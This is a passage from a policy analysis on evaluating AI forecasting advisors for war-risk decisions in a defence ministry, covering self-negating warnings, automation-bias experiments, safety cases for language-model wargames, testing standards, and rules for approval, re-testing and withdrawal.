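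A correct warning can look exaggerated if officials act on it. Suppose an advisor correctly estimates a 30% chance of war for each of 100 incidents, and officials respond with precautions that cut the risk to 10%. About ten wars follow instead of 30, so the advisor appears to have overstated the risk threefold. If the developer then lowers those estimates to 10%, officials may stop taking the precautions, and about 20 more wars would follow. At Al Asad in 2020, a forecast of heavy American casualties would have looked like a false alarm, although General McKenzie believed that moving half the troops out prevented those casualties.

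The ministry can't remove this problem, but it can keep records that make it visible. For each incident, staff should write down what they had planned before they saw the forecast, what they did afterwards, and whether the other side could see what they did. The advisor should give two probabilities of escalation, one assuming the ministry does no more than it had planned and one assuming it takes a named precaution. Only the forecast that matches what the ministry did can be scored. Those scores can still be biased, since officials tend to take precautions in the incidents that worry them most, sometimes because of intelligence the advisor never had. The incidents they leave alone will be the safer ones, so the advisor's "no precaution" forecasts may look too high.

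A trial period in which decision-makers don't see the forecasts measures accuracy more cleanly, but withholding a 60% forecast of war would be hard to defend. The ministry should therefore set a probability above which the evaluators must pass a forecast on. It could also show forecasts for minor incidents, such as interceptions at sea, to duty officers in a random half of cases. If the forecasts helped officers cut the share of incidents ending in a collision or a shot from 30% to 20%, the trial would need about 590 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. That is feasible for a busy navy, but reaching that number with confrontations between states would take decades.

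When a warning leads to action and no war follows, historians or intelligence analysts can look for evidence that the other side had been preparing to attack, such as orders, fuel deliveries or later testimony. The reviewers should not belong to the office that issued the warning, since it has an incentive to conclude that the warning prevented an attack. Cases without clear evidence should stay in the record as undecided rather than count as false alarms.

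### How officials use machine advice

People who work with automated systems make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying on a system too much, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no alert sounded. Algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest study in a security setting, an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Responses also depended on whether Horowitz and Kahn had described the human or AI aid as highly competent, so a vendor's description of an advisor could affect how far officials follow it.

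Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups took the same test, in which they identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias and less aversion. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets took the test in May 2025, about two years after the public, and many people learned to use AI in between. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

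These results may not carry over to crisis forecasts, because a target is either hostile or not, whereas a 13% chance of war can't be checked on the spot. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite is more worrying for an advisor on war, because it found that people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. In the example with 1,000 incidents, the advisor stayed silent 765 times. It was right 760 times, and the other five incidents were wars. Officials would learn from this record to stop looking when the advisor is silent.

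In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants adjusted too little to the AI's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own evidence, and put in less effort when the AI was confident. A ministry can guard against this by having officials write down their own estimate, with reasons, before they see the advisor's.

The 2023 CSIS wargames, sometimes cited as evidence about AI in crisis decisions, compared two groups that differed only in whether they received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. None of the 29 players received advice from a machine. CSIS found no significant difference in the players' overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was, but in the last round, players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities chose a significantly harsher conventional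 response. With so few players, the games could easily have missed other effects. The harsher response is still a reason for a government to consider telling rivals something about how it uses its advisor, since secrecy might make them respond more forcefully.

None of these experiments tested whether a base rate, a range or a dissenting model changes an official's decision. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders who share one model lose the variety of views that lets somebody notice what the model missed. This is a reason to add a second model, though they did not test it experimentally. The second model should come from a different developer, since one model playing several advisers tends to give similar advice in each role.

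Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls for repeated wargames that vary one feature at a time, such as whether players have AI support. A suitable experiment would give all officials the same dossier and vary only the forecast: none, "13%", "13%, and 58 of 578 similar cases", "10% to 25%", or conflicting forecasts from two models. Detecting a change from 30% to 50% in the share who mobilize would take about 90 officials per version, or 450 in all, more than 15 times as many as CSIS had. Until somebody runs this experiment, showing the base rate and the range is justified because they are accurate, but a ministry shouldn't count on either to improve decisions.

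Officials also need to check the facts behind a forecast. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to act on an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had used AI to write it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, relays that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and that one source believed the incident "almost started a war". Keating calls it a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but how the analyst used the AI and how the error was found are not public. A well-calibrated advisor that received the same false report would probably have given a bad forecast too.

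### The demand for a safety case

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames that use language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by outsiders, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Matlin would still use open-ended wargames to look for failures in AI agents that influence decisions, but he holds that neither passing such a game nor ordinary benchmarks can establish that an agent is safe.

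He names five ways these games can fail. The examples and checks below illustrate how each might arise in a ministry.

| Failure mode | How it might appear | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who already wants to mobilize presents the game as neutral evidence | Record the minister's plan before the game |
| Adjudication opacity | The model acting as referee rules that a blockade worked, and nobody can find out why | Have people re-judge a sample of rulings |
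| Role collapse | The models playing rival states begin to reason alike | Ask outsiders to guess which state made each move |
| Escalation through adjudication | A player orders a patrol and the referee describes an attack | Compare orders with the described results |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of a letter of regret like the one that ended the Hainan crisis | Replay past crises under disguise and look for the real way out |

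One objection is that human advice rarely meets this standard either, since ministers don't ask for a safety case before listening to a general. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs Stanford's wargaming initiative, told Keating that "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers" who never questioned where their data came from. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes wargames with human players as costly and opaque. A ministry that bans the AI game and relies on an untested human one may be no safer.

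This reply is a good argument for comparing officials who have the advisor with officials who don't, rather than comparing the advisor with perfection. It is a weaker argument for skipping the safety case, because a flawed model can mislead every office that uses it on the same day, while a poor analyst misleads only one. Schneider herself added that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. A model is also far easier to test than a person. It can work through 1,000 disguised border clashes overnight, which no general would do, so it's reasonable to require more evidence from the advisor.

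Matlin's demand is also easier to meet for forecasts than for wargames. A ministry can score forecasts of border clashes against what happened and use the scores as evidence in a safety case, but it can't do that with a simulated war. For now, a ministry could reasonably approve an advisor for forecasting, and use wargames only to generate possibilities for people to examine.

### What the official rules require

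Official commitments are much firmer about testing systems than about what a system must achieve to pass. When the US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to examine whether existing methods could fulfil promises like this one. They found eight assumptions behind the practices, such as that a system behaves the same way when testers repeat a test. All eight are less reliable for AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and remember earlier work. An agency can therefore complete every required test without learning how the system will behave in use.

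The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons sets testing requirements for weapon systems, which don't include a program that only gives officials a probability of war. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, the declaration calls on states to train people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. Neither passage sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases, so a ministry that wants a pass mark for forecasts of war will have to write its own.

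It also has to decide who applies the pass mark. The advocacy group ARI has proposed a senior "Wargaming Czar" who would report to the Secretary of War, standardize the adoption of AI and establish measures of effectiveness. A single office would at least end the present patchwork, but an official whose job is to spread AI wargaming should not also judge whether it works. A crisis advisor's evaluators should be independent of its developer and the office that uses it. They need access to the secret forecasts and the authority to suspend the system.

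### Approval, re-testing and withdrawal

Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't support broad claims about how an AI agent will behave, but that testers may be able to support narrow ones as methods improve. For a crisis advisor, a narrow claim might be that one version can forecast, within 24 hours of a border clash between two non-nuclear states, whether the fighting will kill 1,000 soldiers within 90 days. Approval for that use should not extend to recommending air strikes or estimating the chance of nuclear use.

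The evaluators should approve the advisor only if it has a good scorecard and, in a trial with the officials who will use it, those with the advisor decide at least as well as those without. The trial should include some cases in which the advisor is badly wrong, to see whether anyone notices. Some dossiers should have the states' names swapped to check for bias, because Jensen and colleagues cite a test based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western states and disfavoured Russia.

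Ministers, not the developer, should set the warning level for each precaution, because they are accountable for the harm from both needless warnings and missed ones. Each forecast should come with its base rate, its range, and the date and source of the facts it relies on. Someone who has not relied on the advisor should check those facts against the original sources before the government takes any step that the other side can see. Because this takes time, the ministry should decide beforehand which inexpensive precautions it can take in the meantime without the other side noticing.

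The approval needs an expiry date and a named person responsible for it, as Richard and colleagues recommend for uncertainty that testing can't remove. They note that evidence can go out of date without an announced update, because an agent that keeps a memory is no longer quite the system the testers examined. Clearing the advisor's memory between incidents would reduce that problem.

A new model version should lose the old version's approval until it passes its own tests. *Institutional Red-Teaming* similarly requires recertification, because its results from seven models may not hold for newer versions. The quickest check is to run the same 200 dossiers through both versions. If the average forecast rises from 5% to 9%, the old recalibration no longer fits, although the comparison can't show which version is closer to the truth. The evaluators would then need to fit a new correction on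 recent incidents. League and Dawson's border game suggests that changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or source of data | Keep the approved version running and test the new one beside it |
| New region or type of dispute | Use count-based estimates until the evaluators extend the approval |
| A warning rested on an invented or outdated fact | Suspend warnings until the evaluators find the cause |
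| The developer changed the model without notice | Suspend the advisor |
| Three wars in 100 incidents that the advisor put at 0.7% | Suspend the advisor and review every recent low forecast |
| Four or fewer wars after 50 warnings at 19%, with no precautions taken | Suspend warnings and recalibrate |
| The approval expires | Stop using the advisor until it passes again |

The two numerical rules would each suspend a well-calibrated advisor about 3% of the time, if the incidents are independent. One war after a 0.7% forecast should prompt a review but not automatic withdrawal, since about one war is expected for every 140 such forecasts. The rule on false alarms counts only warnings after which officials took no precautions, because peace after they acted may mean the precautions worked.

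The ministry can realistically withdraw the advisor only if it can manage without it. Ministry staff should keep making their own estimates from past cases while the advisor is running, and at least once a year the ministry should rehearse a crisis with the advisor switched off.
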